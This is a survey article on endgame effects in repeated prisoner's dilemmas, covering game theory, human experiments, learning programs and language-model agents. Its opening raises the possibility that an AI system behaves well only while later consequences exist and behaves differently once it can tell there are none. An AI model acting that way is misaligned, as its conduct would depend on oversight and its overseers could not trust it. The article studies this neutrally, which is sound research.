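# Endgame and horizon effects in reinforcement learners and language-model agents

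## Why a known last round matters

An endgame effect is a fall in cooperation as people or programs near the end of an interaction whose length they know. A player who cooperates only because the partner can reward or punish them later has no reason to cooperate in the last round, when the partner can no longer respond. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play a hundred rounds of a game suited to studying this in early 1950, and psychologists and economists have run many such experiments since. AI researchers now study whether learning programs and language models show the same effect, since a system that behaves well because of later consequences might behave differently once it can tell that there will be none.

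The number of rounds in a game is its horizon. In a game with a known end, the players know which round is the last. In a game with a hidden end, the experimenter has fixed the last round but does not tell the players which one it is. A game with a random end stops after each round with a fixed probability. (Chess programmers use "horizon effect" for something else, the mistakes of a program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead and misses what lies just beyond.)

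### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the evidence comes from one game. Two players, here Ann and Bob, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and then collect points. In each cell below, Ann's points come first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets her more points in both cases, and the same is true for Bob. So two players who each want as many points as possible end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that this argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs, so Ann need not know what Bob wants or whether he is thinking at all.

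Researchers label the four payoffs T (temptation, 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (sucker, 0), and any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. They usually also require 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that the players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Now suppose Ann and Bob play ten rounds, and both know there will be ten. Each can see the other's past moves, so Bob can reward or punish Ann's earlier choices. He might play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying Ann's previous move. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation would earn each of them 30 points.

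Backward induction solves the game from its last round to its first. Nothing follows round 10, so it is the same as the single game above, and both players defect. In round 9, Ann knows that Bob will defect in round 10 whatever she does now, so her choice affects only the points from round 9, and she gets more of them by defecting. Bob reasons the same way. The same argument applies to round 8 and every earlier round, so both players defect all ten times and collect 10 points each.

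Constant defection by both players is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's from every position the game could reach, including positions that never arise in actual play.

The argument contains two claims with very different assumptions. The first, that players defect in the last round, follows from the payoff table alone. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) note that defecting in the final round of their ten-round games is optimal whatever a player believes about the partner. The second claim, that defection spreads to earlier and earlier rounds (unravelling), depends on what each player expects of the other.

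Suppose Ann is sure that Bob plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating throughout earns her 30 points. Defecting only in round 10 earns 32, because Bob cannot retaliate after the last round. Defecting in rounds 9 and 10 adds 5 and then 1 to the 24 points from the first eight rounds, for a total of 30. If Ann is perfectly rational and holds this belief, she will therefore defect only in the last round.

Suppose instead that she expects Bob to cooperate through round 9 and then defect. Matching him would earn her 28 points, while defecting one round before he does would earn her 30. If Bob foresees this, he gains by defecting in round 8, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The player who defects first gets 2 points more than by matching the partner, but once the partner also starts defecting in that round, both finish with 2 points less than if they had both started a round later.

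To defect in round 9 for this reason, Ann must expect Bob to defect in round 10. To defect in round 8, she must also expect Bob to foresee her own defection in round 10, and each earlier round adds another layer of beliefs about beliefs. Wlodek Rabinowicz and other philosophers object that the players must keep expecting rational defection even after a long run of cooperation that the theory rules out. Others argue that the assumptions undermine themselves, because if Ann could make Bob doubt her rationality by cooperating, and so get him to cooperate for most of the game, then cooperating would be rational for her.

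In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose length is known, the last round and the rounds before it provide separate evidence about a player. A player who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects has understood the payoffs and when the game ends, but didn't need to consider how the partner reasons. A player who starts defecting in round 7 may be trying to defect before the partner does. A player who cooperates in round 10 either wants something besides its own points, has missed the payoffs or the fact that the game is ending, or is following a habit that ignores them.

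In 1950, Flood and Dresher showed John Nash a draft about their experiment. In his comments, which Flood printed as a footnote, Nash distinguished games of fixed length from games of indefinite length and doubted that anyone could reason backwards through a hundred moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length do behave much like people in games of indefinite length, except in the final few rounds.

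### A random end

If a game may stop after any round, backward induction has nowhere to start. Let p be the probability that the game goes on after each round, and suppose that Bob answers any defection by defecting forever, a strategy that game theorists call Grim. If Ann always cooperates, she gets 3 points now, 3 more with probability p, 3 more with probability p², and so on:

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p)

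If she defects now, she gets 5 points once and then 1 point in each round that the game survives:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p / (1 − p)

Cooperation does at least as well when 3 / (1 − p) ≥ 5 + p / (1 − p). Multiplying by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, which holds when p is at least 0.5. In general, the threshold is (T − R) / (T − P), here (5 − 3) / (5 − 1). Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the same threshold in the form g / (1 + g), where g is the gain from cheating a cooperator divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With these payoffs, g is 1.

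A player in round 50 has the same prospects as a player in round 1, so if cooperation was the better choice at the start, it still is. A game that continues with probability 0.9 after each round lasts ten rounds on average, as long as the fixed game above, but cooperating against Grim earns an expected 30 points and defecting immediately earns only 14. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium, which it cannot be in the fixed game. A value of p above the threshold does not guarantee cooperation, because constant defection is also an equilibrium: if Bob is going to defect regardless, Ann should as well.

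The figure of 0.5 also depends on the harshest available punishment. Tit-for-tat forgives a player who returns to cooperating, so a player loses less by defecting once, and with these payoffs p must be at least two thirds to remove the gain from defecting. The required p also rises when a player is unsure of the partner's strategy. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to play Grim or to always defect, and she is choosing between the same two strategies. Grim is then her better choice only when p is at least 0.6.

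A constant stopping probability works like a discount factor, the number by which a player multiplies a payoff's value for each round it is delayed. If the game continues after each round with probability p, three points due two rounds from now have an expected value of 3p² points. A player who was certain the game would go on forever, but who discounted payoffs by a factor of p per round, would value them the same. The two cases are mathematically equivalent, though people might treat them differently. *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2025) compares the usual random stopping rule with three procedures that separate the expected number of rounds from the discount factor.

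Strictly, the argument for cooperation requires a game with no upper limit on its length. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed that backward induction applies whenever both players know some maximum length, however large. If a shopkeeper and a customer agree that they will do business at most a trillion times, they can reason back from the trillionth sale to cheating on the first. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the problem to the assumption that both parties know the exact chance of continuing at every stage, and know that the other knows it. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to permit cooperation. There is therefore no single theoretical prediction for a game with a hidden end, because much depends on what the players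 guess about its length and about each other's guesses.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Cooperation can also survive a known last round. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) kept the fixed number of rounds and the selfish players, but Bob now thinks there is a small probability, q, that Ann can only play tit-for-tat.

At the start of ten rounds, Bob doesn't know whether Ann plays tit-for-tat or is calculating, and in the worst case a calculating Ann would defect every time. If he cooperates in the first round and she always defects, he scores 1 point less than if he had defected from the start. If she plays tit-for-tat, he can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns him 32 points instead of the 14 he would get by always defecting. He risks 1 point to gain 18, so cooperating in the first round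 is worthwhile if q, the probability that she plays tit-for-tat, is greater than 1 in 19, or about 5 percent.

A calculating Ann can work this out too. Once she does something a tit-for-tat player would not do, Bob knows she is calculating, so backward induction applies and both defect to the end. While many rounds remain, continued cooperation is worth far more to her than the 2 extra points from cheating. She therefore behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so Bob learns nothing by watching her and still has reason to cooperate. As the end approaches, she has fewer rounds of cooperation to lose, and at some point cheating becomes worth it. Both players act rationally throughout, cooperating early and defecting late.

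Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds containing any defection has a ceiling that depends on q but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game both players must cooperate in nearly every round. If one also excludes equilibria that another equilibrium would improve on for both players, neither player defects while more than a certain number of rounds remain. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula puts that number at 3 + 6/q, which is 63 rounds when q is 10 percent. They acknowledge that this bound is loose, so defection may well begin much later than the formula allows. The theorem establishes very little about a ten-round game, because it rules out defection in the opening round only if q is above 6/7.

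Ann and Bob may cooperate even if Bob knows that Ann is calculating, as long as she is unsure whether he knows. She will imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he will pretend to be deceived because the pretence benefits him too.

Other kinds of doubt about the partner have weaker effects. In a second model, each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then an equilibrium, but it requires both players to have this suspicion, and constant defection is also an equilibrium. Cooperation can also arise without any doubt about the partner. According to Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Roy Radner showed in 1986 that it can arise among players who are content to come close to the best available payoff. In the ten-round game against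 tit-for-tat, a player who never defects gives up only 2 of the 32 points available.

Early cooperation followed by late defection can arise in many ways, so the pattern alone does not show what led a player to it. Two shrewd players with a slight doubt about each other could produce it, and so could players who reason only a step or two ahead.

### Learning programs and language-model agents

In reinforcement learning, a program observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, the training procedure makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. An episode is one complete run, such as a ten-round game, and the next one starts from scratch. A policy is the program's rule for turning each observation into an action or a set of probabilities over actions.

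A program of this kind could learn to defect late without reasoning about its partner. If it tries defecting in round 10 often enough, training strengthens the habit, because defecting there earns more reward than cooperating. Once its partner has learned the same thing, cooperating in round 9 no longer improves the reward in round 10, so defecting in round 9 starts to earn more as well. Over thousands of episodes, trial and error could reproduce the result of backward induction. This requires a time-aware agent, one whose input includes the round number or some clue to it, because a policy that receives identical observations in rounds 5 and 10 has to treat them alike.

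Designers of reinforcement learners usually also set a discount factor. If the game ends at random, the effective discount factor is the designer's factor multiplied by the probability that the game continues. With a continuation probability of 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.5, the effective factor is 0.45. Cooperation then fails the test against Grim, although it would pass with the continuation probability alone.

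A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and developers usually train it further to follow instructions. In a language-model agent, software describes the situation in the model's input, called the prompt, then treats the model's reply as an action, carries it out and reports the result in the next prompt. Pal and colleagues label the two options L and R, list the points for each combination, state what both sides chose in the previous round and ask the model for a single letter. An experimenter can change the horizon by changing one sentence in the prompt, which can mention "several rounds", give a probability of stopping after each round or specify exactly ten rounds.

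In such an experiment, the language model normally does not learn from reward as it plays. Its move in round 10 depends on its prompt and its earlier training, which very likely included textbook accounts of the prisoner's dilemma. A model that defects in the last round may have worked out that defection is the better move there, or it may be repeating a well-known answer.

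## People and simple learning programs, 1986 to 2013

People who play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can learn from one game to the next, which a language model in a typical experiment does not do. A player who loses points to a last-round defection may defect earlier next time. To find out whether this happens, economists have people play the same short game many times, usually with a new anonymous partner each time so that nobody can repay a partner for an earlier game.

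### Defection moves earlier

Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 games of ten rounds each. The students sat in separate rooms and gave their choices over an intercom. Mutual cooperation paid each student 60 pfennigs and mutual defection paid 10. A student who defected against a cooperator earned 145, and the cooperator lost 50. Before each choice, the students predicted what their opponent would do, and they wrote down reasons for their decisions. The experimenters gave them the impression that they would never meet the same opponent twice, but each student faced the same five people in rotation.

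The students learned to cooperate before they learned to defect at the end. In the third game, only 6 of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least four rounds in a row and then, once somebody defected, stopped cooperating for good. In the thirteenth game 16 pairs did so, and in the last game 17. Selten and Stoecker treat this as evidence against the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a slight doubt about the partner keeps selfish players cooperating until late in the game. That model predicts the pattern from the first game, without any learning.

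From the thirteenth game to the twenty-fifth, the average round in which students intended to first defect fell from 9.2 to 7.4. It fell in all six groups, but in the last game it was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another. Three students intended, on principle, to cooperate through round 10 in all of these games. Selten and Stoecker counted this as an intention to defect in round 11.

If the opponent defects in round 7, nobody can see whether the student would have waited until round 8 or round 10. This happened in 198 of 621 cases. Selten and Stoecker used the students' written reasons to settle 84 of them and estimated the other 114 from the students' predictions and earlier behaviour. They also left out games without sustained cooperation, and Embrey and colleagues object that the average might have fallen only because the set of included games kept changing. That cannot be the whole explanation,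 because in four of the six groups every pair qualified in every game from the thirteenth on, and the average fell in all four.

### A learning rule for the round of first defection

Selten and Stoecker explain the drift with a rule that does not require students to reason about their opponent's beliefs. Each student keeps one number, k, from game to game, which is the round in which they intend to first defect. After a game with sustained cooperation, the student compares k with what happened.

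- If the opponent defected before round k, the student lowers k by one with probability α.
- If both defected in round k, the student lowers k by one with probability β.
- If the student defected first, the student raises k by one with probability γ, unless k is already 10.

In all other cases k does not change. A student whose opponent defected first has an obvious reason to defect earlier next time. A student who defected in the same round as the opponent has a weaker reason, so Selten and Stoecker expect α to be larger than β. A student who defected first is left wondering whether the opponent would have cooperated for several more rounds, unless the defection came in round 10.

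Suppose Ann plans to defect in round 10 and Bob in round 8. Bob defects in round 8, and both defect in rounds 9 and 10. Ann then moves her planned defection to round 9 with probability α, and Bob moves his to round 9 with probability γ. If both change and meet again, they defect together in round 9, and afterwards each moves to round 8 with probability β. The three probabilities determine whether defection in a population shifts towards the start of the game or stays near its end.

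Selten and Stoecker computed the outcome for a very large population in which everyone has the same three probabilities, α, β and γ, and nobody at first intends to defect. In the long run, nearly all intended defections fell in either the last three rounds or the first three, depending on the probabilities. The switch was abrupt. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.4, raising α from 0.264 to 0.265 moved intended defections from rounds 8–10 to rounds 1–3.

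Under the rule, the latest intended round in a small group can never rise. As long as α and β are positive and γ is below 1, it always has some chance of falling, so cooperation must eventually disappear. This could take a very long time, and it might not happen at all if students occasionally made moves that the rule forbids. Selten and Stoecker therefore leave open whether their students would have stopped cooperating in a much longer experiment.

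The rule fits the data fairly well. Only 21 of 585 reactions went in a direction it excludes. Selten and Stoecker also estimated α, β and γ for each student from the first 20 games and then simulated the last five. In all five groups they could test, the simulated ranking of students by the size of their shift roughly matched the actual ranking, and the match was statistically significant in three. But each estimate rests on only a few games.

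### First defections that came later

Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) reported what looked like the opposite result in a direct test of the reputation model. As Embrey and colleagues describe the design, every participant made 200 choices. One group played 20 games of ten rounds, keeping the same partner within each game. Another group changed partners after every round, so its members could not build reputations. Two more groups played ten-round games in which the partner might be a computer playing tit-for-tat, with a probability of 50 percent in one group and 0.1 percent in the other.

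Cooperation was most common among people with the 50 percent chance and least common among those who changed partners every round, as the reputation model predicts. There was still some cooperation among people who changed partners, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic.

Among the 14 people who played ten-round games with human partners, cooperation in the first round rose from 36 percent in the first game to 86 percent in the twentieth, while cooperation in the last round fell from 14 percent to zero. Over the same games, the average round of first defection rose from 1.5 to 5.5, which suggests that practice was leading these players away from backward induction.

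Embrey and colleagues reanalysed the original data from five such experiments, with 340 participants in all. In their first games, many participants defected, returned to cooperation and defected again. With practice, most settled on what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy. They cooperated until some chosen round and defected from then on, or started defecting earlier if either player defected. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the share of play consistent with a threshold strategy rose from 29 percent in the first game to 79 percent in the last.

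Suppose Ann plans from the beginning to defect in round 8, but in half of her early games she defects in round 1 to see what happens. Her average first defection comes in round 4.5. Later she stops experimenting and changes her planned defection from round 8 to round 7, so her average rises to 7. She appears to be defecting later even though she now plans to defect earlier. Selten and Stoecker largely avoided this problem by measuring intentions only after sustained cooperation and only from the thirteenth game on.

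Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment at New York University, in which each participant played up to 30 games. They combined horizons of four and eight rounds with two sets of payoffs. In both sets, each player earned 51 if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. With the hard payoffs, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 87 and the cooperator earned 5. With the easy payoffs, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22.

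To compare these games, they calculated how confident a player must be that the partner will reciprocate. They assumed that each player either uses Grim, which answers any defection by defecting forever, or always defects. Grim is the better choice when the probability that the partner uses it exceeds

ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

Here H is the number of rounds, g is the gain from cheating a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both g and ℓ are divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In Ann and Bob's ten-round game, g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5, so a chance of 1 in 17 is enough.

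| Payoffs and rounds | Required confidence | Cooperation in first round, games 1–15 and 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 1–15 and 16–30 | Average first defection, games 1–15 and 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 4 rounds | 100% | 29%, 20% | 4%, 3% | 1.5, 1.3 |
| Hard, 8 rounds | 41% | 49%, 57% | 8%, 4% | 2.8, 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49%, 45% | 10%, 4% | 1.9, 1.7 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80%, 88% | 9%, 3% | 5.3, 5.3 |

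A longer game mainly makes cooperation more valuable, while the most a cautious cooperator can lose to a defector stays the same. Many researchers had assumed instead that people cooperate more in longer games because it is hard to reason backwards through many rounds. The two middle rows of the table are evidence against this. An eight-round game takes twice as many steps of backward induction as a four-round game, but the two games required the same confidence in the partner, and their rates of first-round cooperation did not differ significantly.

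Cooperation was unravelling in the easy eight-round game, even though the average round of first defection stayed the same. Among pairs in which both players cooperated in the first round, defection came earlier as players gained experience, and the most common round for cooperation to break down became about one round earlier for every ten games played.

Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated a thousand games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could remain above 80 percent even after many games, while overall cooperation in the other three versions soon fell below 10 percent. When they gave the simulated players from the easy eight-round version the hard payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. In these simulations, the speed of unravelling depended far more on the payoffs than on who was playing,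 although a model fitted to 30 games is weak evidence about behavior in the thousandth.

The longest experiment with real people that Embrey and colleagues describe supports the same conclusion. Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. First defections moved earlier, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of participants never defected before their partner did, even though this cost them a lot of money.

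When people cooperate less in the last round, they may have been cooperating earlier for the sake of later rewards, or they may have been repaying kindness with kindness and expect less of it from their partner at the end. According to Embrey and colleagues, experiments by Reuben and Suetens (2012) and by Cabral and colleagues (2014) separated these motives and found that people cooperated mainly for the sake of later rewards.

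### Guessing when a random game will stop

People may also defect late when they haven't been told which round is the last. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had participants play against a computer that always used Grim, and told them exactly how it would respond. Participants also knew the fixed probability that the game would continue after each round. The study used three samples, two of university students and one of online workers.

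Each player earned 75 points when both cooperated and 30 when both defected, while a player who defected against a cooperator earned 120. With these payoffs, cooperating against Grim is worthwhile when the continuation probability is above 0.5, as in Ann and Bob's game. A player with good reason to cooperate in the first round had equally good reason to cooperate in every later round.

Many participants nevertheless cooperated for a while and then defected. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing" and interpret it as a gamble that the current round will be the last. Some people may wrongly believe that a game becomes more likely to stop the longer it lasts.

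Duffy and colleagues had not expected end-timing when they planned the experiment, and some of it could be confusion. Depending on the sample, between 40 and 54 percent of participants cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the computer was then certain to defect for the rest of the game. But that mistake became rarer with practice, while end-timing became more common. There was also some evidence that people who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to end-time. Deliberate guessing about when the game would end explains these facts better than confusion does. If so, comparing games with a known end to games with a random end could understate the effect of knowing the last round, because some people in the random games also play as if the end is near.

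### What a learning program must observe

How far defection spreads in a learning program depends on whether its partner is also learning. The table gives Ann's points over ten rounds if she cooperates until some round and then defects until the end. Bob plays tit-for-tat in both columns, except that in the second he always defects in round 10.

| Ann first defects in | Bob plays tit-for-tat | Bob also always defects in round 10 |
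|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Round 8 | 28 | 28 |
| Round 9 | 30 | 30 |
| Round 10 | 32 | 28 |
| Never | 30 | 27 |

Suppose Ann is a program that uses Q-learning. For each situation and action, a Q-learner stores an estimate of the total reward from that point to the end of the game. After each round, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it just received plus its highest estimate for the next situation.

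Suppose Ann's input includes the round number and Bob's previous move. If Bob plays tit-for-tat and Ann has cooperated in every earlier round, her estimates for round 10 approach 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so she learns to defect there. In round 9, cooperating earns her 3 points and then 5 in the last round, for a total of 8, while defecting earns 5 and then 1, for a total of 6. She therefore cooperates through round 9 and defects only in round 10, finishing with 32 points. More training does not change this because Bob's strategy is fixed.

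If Bob also learns to defect in round 10, cooperating in round 9 earns Ann 3 points and then 1, a total of 4, while defecting in round 9 still earns her 6. She learns to defect from round 9 and scores 30 instead of 28. Bob then gains by defecting from round 8, and the two can keep defecting earlier, towards the start of the game. This unravelling requires both players to learn, so an experimenter who tests a learner only against a fixed tit-for-tat program will never see it, however capable the learner is.

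None of this can happen if Ann sees only the two players' previous moves, because every round that follows mutual cooperation looks the same to her. If her policy is to defect after mutual cooperation, she defects in round 2, and if it is to cooperate, she still cooperates in round 10. A fixed rule of this kind can earn at most 30 points against tit-for-tat, 2 fewer than Ann earns when she knows the round number.

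Choosing at random hardly helps. Suppose she cooperates in round 1 and after that defects with probability d whenever both players have just cooperated. To defect for the first time in round 10, she must first cooperate in rounds 2 through 9, so the probability is d(1 − d)⁸. Even with the best value of d, 1/9, this happens in only about 4 percent of games. When such a learner cooperates in the last round, its cooperation is not evidence of what it would do if it knew which round it was.

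A program that does not receive the round number could still work it out by counting, if it has a memory and knows the length of the game. In Mor and Rosenschein, *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, counting takes time. The two players have a fixed number of clock ticks, each comparison takes one tick, and a player who has not chosen by the end of a tick misses that round. Grim needs one comparison per round, to check whether the partner cooperated. To defect only in the last round, a player must also compare a counter with the length of the game. The extra comparison makes the player miss a move, which a partner playing Grim treats as a defection and punishes. The player therefore loses more by counting than it could gain by defecting in the last round, and cooperation to the end is an equilibrium. The proof depends on this very tight time limit, which does not apply to a program that receives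 the round number as part of its input.

### Evolving populations

Unravelling can also occur without any individual learning, if strategies that score well simply become more common. In Lindgren and Verendel (2013), *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the population is infinitely large and every strategy meets every other. The share xᵢ of strategy i changes according to

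dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(sᵢ − s̄ − ε) + ε/n

where sᵢ is the strategy's average score, s̄ is the average for the whole population, ε is the mutation rate and n is the number of strategies. A strategy spreads if it scores above average, and mutation keeps adding small amounts of every strategy.

The first set of strategies depends on the round number by design. Strategy S₁₀ cooperates for all ten rounds unless the partner defects, S₉ cooperates for nine and then defects, and so on down to S₀, which never cooperates. Lindgren and Verendel started with a population of only S₁₀. S₉ spread first because it gained from defecting in the last round, and strategies that defected earlier followed in turn until S₀ dominated. This process closely resembled backward induction, although none of the strategies could reason.

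Cooperation later returned and collapsed in cycles when the mutation rate was high, but did not return when it was low. The cycles occurred because mutation kept producing conditional cooperators. Lindgren and Verendel prove that, with these strategies, a population dominated by S₀ is stable if the mutation rate is low enough.

They then added two strategies, Convincers and Followers. Convincers cooperate in the first two rounds even if the partner starts by defecting. Followers defect in the first round but switch to cooperation if the partner cooperated. In a population of constant defectors, Followers score the same as everyone else, so their numbers can slowly grow by mutation. Once there are enough Followers, Convincers do well and cooperation spreads again, then unravels from the end as before. These cycles continued for many payoffs even at very low mutation rates, and the range of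 payoffs that allowed them was wider in longer games. But as mutation became rarer, the cooperative part of each cycle became a smaller share of it.

These outcomes depend on which strategies the modeller includes. A ten-round game has around 10³⁰⁸ possible strategies, and Lindgren and Verendel simulated at most 29 of them. If the only options were S₀, S₅ and S₁₀, a population of S₁₀ players would be stable. A player who switched to S₅ would exploit the partner once but lose four rounds of mutual cooperation, and would score lower overall with the payoffs in their main simulation. Cooperation unravels in the full set because a strategy can beat its rivals by defecting just one round earlier.

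## Deep reinforcement learners with and without a view of the clock, 2017 to 2022

A deep reinforcement learner uses a neural network instead of a simple Q-learner's table of estimates. A network can take in pictures or joint angles that would never fit in a table, so researchers can study cooperation in games where the players walk around, gather food and get in each other's way. These programs can show an endgame effect only if their input or memory indicates how much time is left. The effect of that information is clearest in tasks with no partner.

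### A deadline with no partner

Most training episodes have a time limit, after which the software resets the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for this limit. It may be part of the task, as in a ten-round game, in which case the program should collect as much reward as it can before time runs out. Or the designer may want behaviour that would work indefinitely, and set a limit only because frequent restarts give the program more varied experience.

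When the limit belongs to the task, Pardo and colleagues argue, the program needs the remaining time as part of its input. They write its value function, the total reward it can expect from now until the end, as

v(s, T − t)

where s is the current situation, T is the length of the episode and t is the number of steps already taken. Suppose Ann and Bob always cooperate and earn 3 points each per round. With ten rounds left, Ann's situation is worth 30 points, and with one round left it is worth 3. If Ann is a program that sees only the previous moves, she has to use one number for both. This is a form of state aliasing, in which different situations look identical to the program.

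During training, the program adjusts its estimate towards a target after each step. In the last step, the target is the reward r just received. In every other step, it is r + γv(s′, T − t − 1), where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. A program without a clock adds the value of the next situation only some of the time for what looks like the same situation, so its estimate settles at an inaccurate average.

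To a program that cannot see the clock, episodes seem to end at random, with a probability that depends on its own behaviour. If it stays in its starting position for a whole episode of T steps, the chance of the episode ending there appears to be 1/T per step, but if it always moves away immediately, the chance appears to be zero.

Pardo and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a task they call the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay and earn nothing, or jump to state B and earn 1 point. It cannot leave B, and it loses 1 point for every further step there. In a ten-step episode, jumping in the first step scores −8, in the ninth 0 and in the tenth 1. A time-aware agent learns to wait for nine steps and then jump. To an agent without a clock, every step in A looks the same, so its best available policy is never to jump.

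Ann faces a similar choice against a partner who plays Grim. She can gain now by defecting, but she then loses reward in each remaining round. In the Last Moment problem, the rules of the task impose the penalty, and there is no other player. A program that learns to defect only in the last round may therefore have learned nothing about its partner except that defecting earlier lowers its reward in the rounds that remain.

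Programs without a clock can also pursue rewards they have no time to reach. In another task, a Q-learner has three steps to reach one of two goals on a grid, worth 50 and 20 points, and loses 1 point for each move. With a separate table for each time step, it heads for the nearest goal if there is enough time and otherwise stays put. Without the clock, high values spread from the cells near the goals to cells that are too far away. For a cell four moves from the larger goal and out of reach of the smaller one, the formula Pardo and colleagues derive gives an estimate of about 12 points. The true value is zero, because the best choice with three steps left is to stand still.

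The remaining time can also change how much risk is worth taking. In the Queue of Cars, a program controls a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50 percent chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80 percent chance of moving it forward but a 10 percent chance of causing a crash, which ends the episode. The program earns 1 point if it reaches the exit and nothing otherwise.

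Suppose the car is one place from the exit. With one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for staying in the queue. With two steps left, the agent should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails. This gets it to the exit 90 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for overtaking in both steps. Pardo and colleagues found that a time-aware agent learned to adapt its choices to the distance and time remaining. Agents without a clock could only learn a fixed mixture of safe and dangerous moves for each position, and the mixture varied with the random starting point of training.

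They then used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method for training neural-network policies, to compare learners with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks. The time-aware learner received one extra number, the remaining time on a scale from −1 to 1. It performed better on several tasks, especially when future rewards were not discounted. Under that condition, the learner without a clock often became much worse during training.

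One of these tasks uses Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, the time-aware agent hopped normally until just before the end, then dived forward to gain a little more distance. Pardo and colleagues compare this to a runner's photo finish. The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but the episode ended first, so the agent lost no reward. The agent without a clock did not learn to dive.

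### Training as if the episode continued

A designer who wants a robot to keep walking does not want it to learn that dive. Removing the time limit would solve the problem but lose the benefits of frequent restarts. Pardo and colleagues propose partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps the limit but changes the learning target. When time runs out, the learner adds its own discounted estimate of future reward, so the target is r + γv(s′) even at the last step. It counts future reward as zero only if the task itself ended the episode, for example because the robot fell over.

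With this change, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours, after training in episodes of only 200 steps. In the grid task, the program learned to go for the more valuable goal at any distance. Pardo and colleagues also trained a ball to push a cube to a series of targets in episodes of 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests lasting 1,000 steps, the learner reached far more targets with the change than without it.

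Partial-episode bootstrapping can remove the reason to defect in the last round of a repeated game. Suppose Ann learns against tit-for-tat in ten-round episodes, sees only the previous moves and discounts by a factor of 0.9 per round. If training treats round 10 as the end, the target after mutual cooperation is 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. With bootstrapping, the target for cooperating is 3 plus the discounted value of continued cooperation, or 30 in total. The target for defecting is 29.3, because Ann would have to accept a round of retaliation before cooperation could resume. She therefore learns to cooperate in round 10, even though no round follows it.

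An experimenter who finds cooperation at the end of an episode thus needs to know what the program could observe and how the training code handled the time limit. In 2018, the tasks in OpenAI Gym, a popular collection of simulated environments, came with a wrapper called TimeLimit that ended episodes when time ran out. Standard learning code treated these timeouts like any other ending. To use partial-episode bootstrapping, Pardo and colleagues had to remove the wrapper and change the code for PPO. They noted that researchers in optimal control had long understood that remaining time matters, but that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked it.

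### Social dilemmas with no last round

Research on cooperation between learning programs often avoids the problem by using games without a last round. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) uses an infinite-horizon prisoner's dilemma as its running example. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) studies an indefinitely long version. Each policy in it consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so it has no access to the round number.

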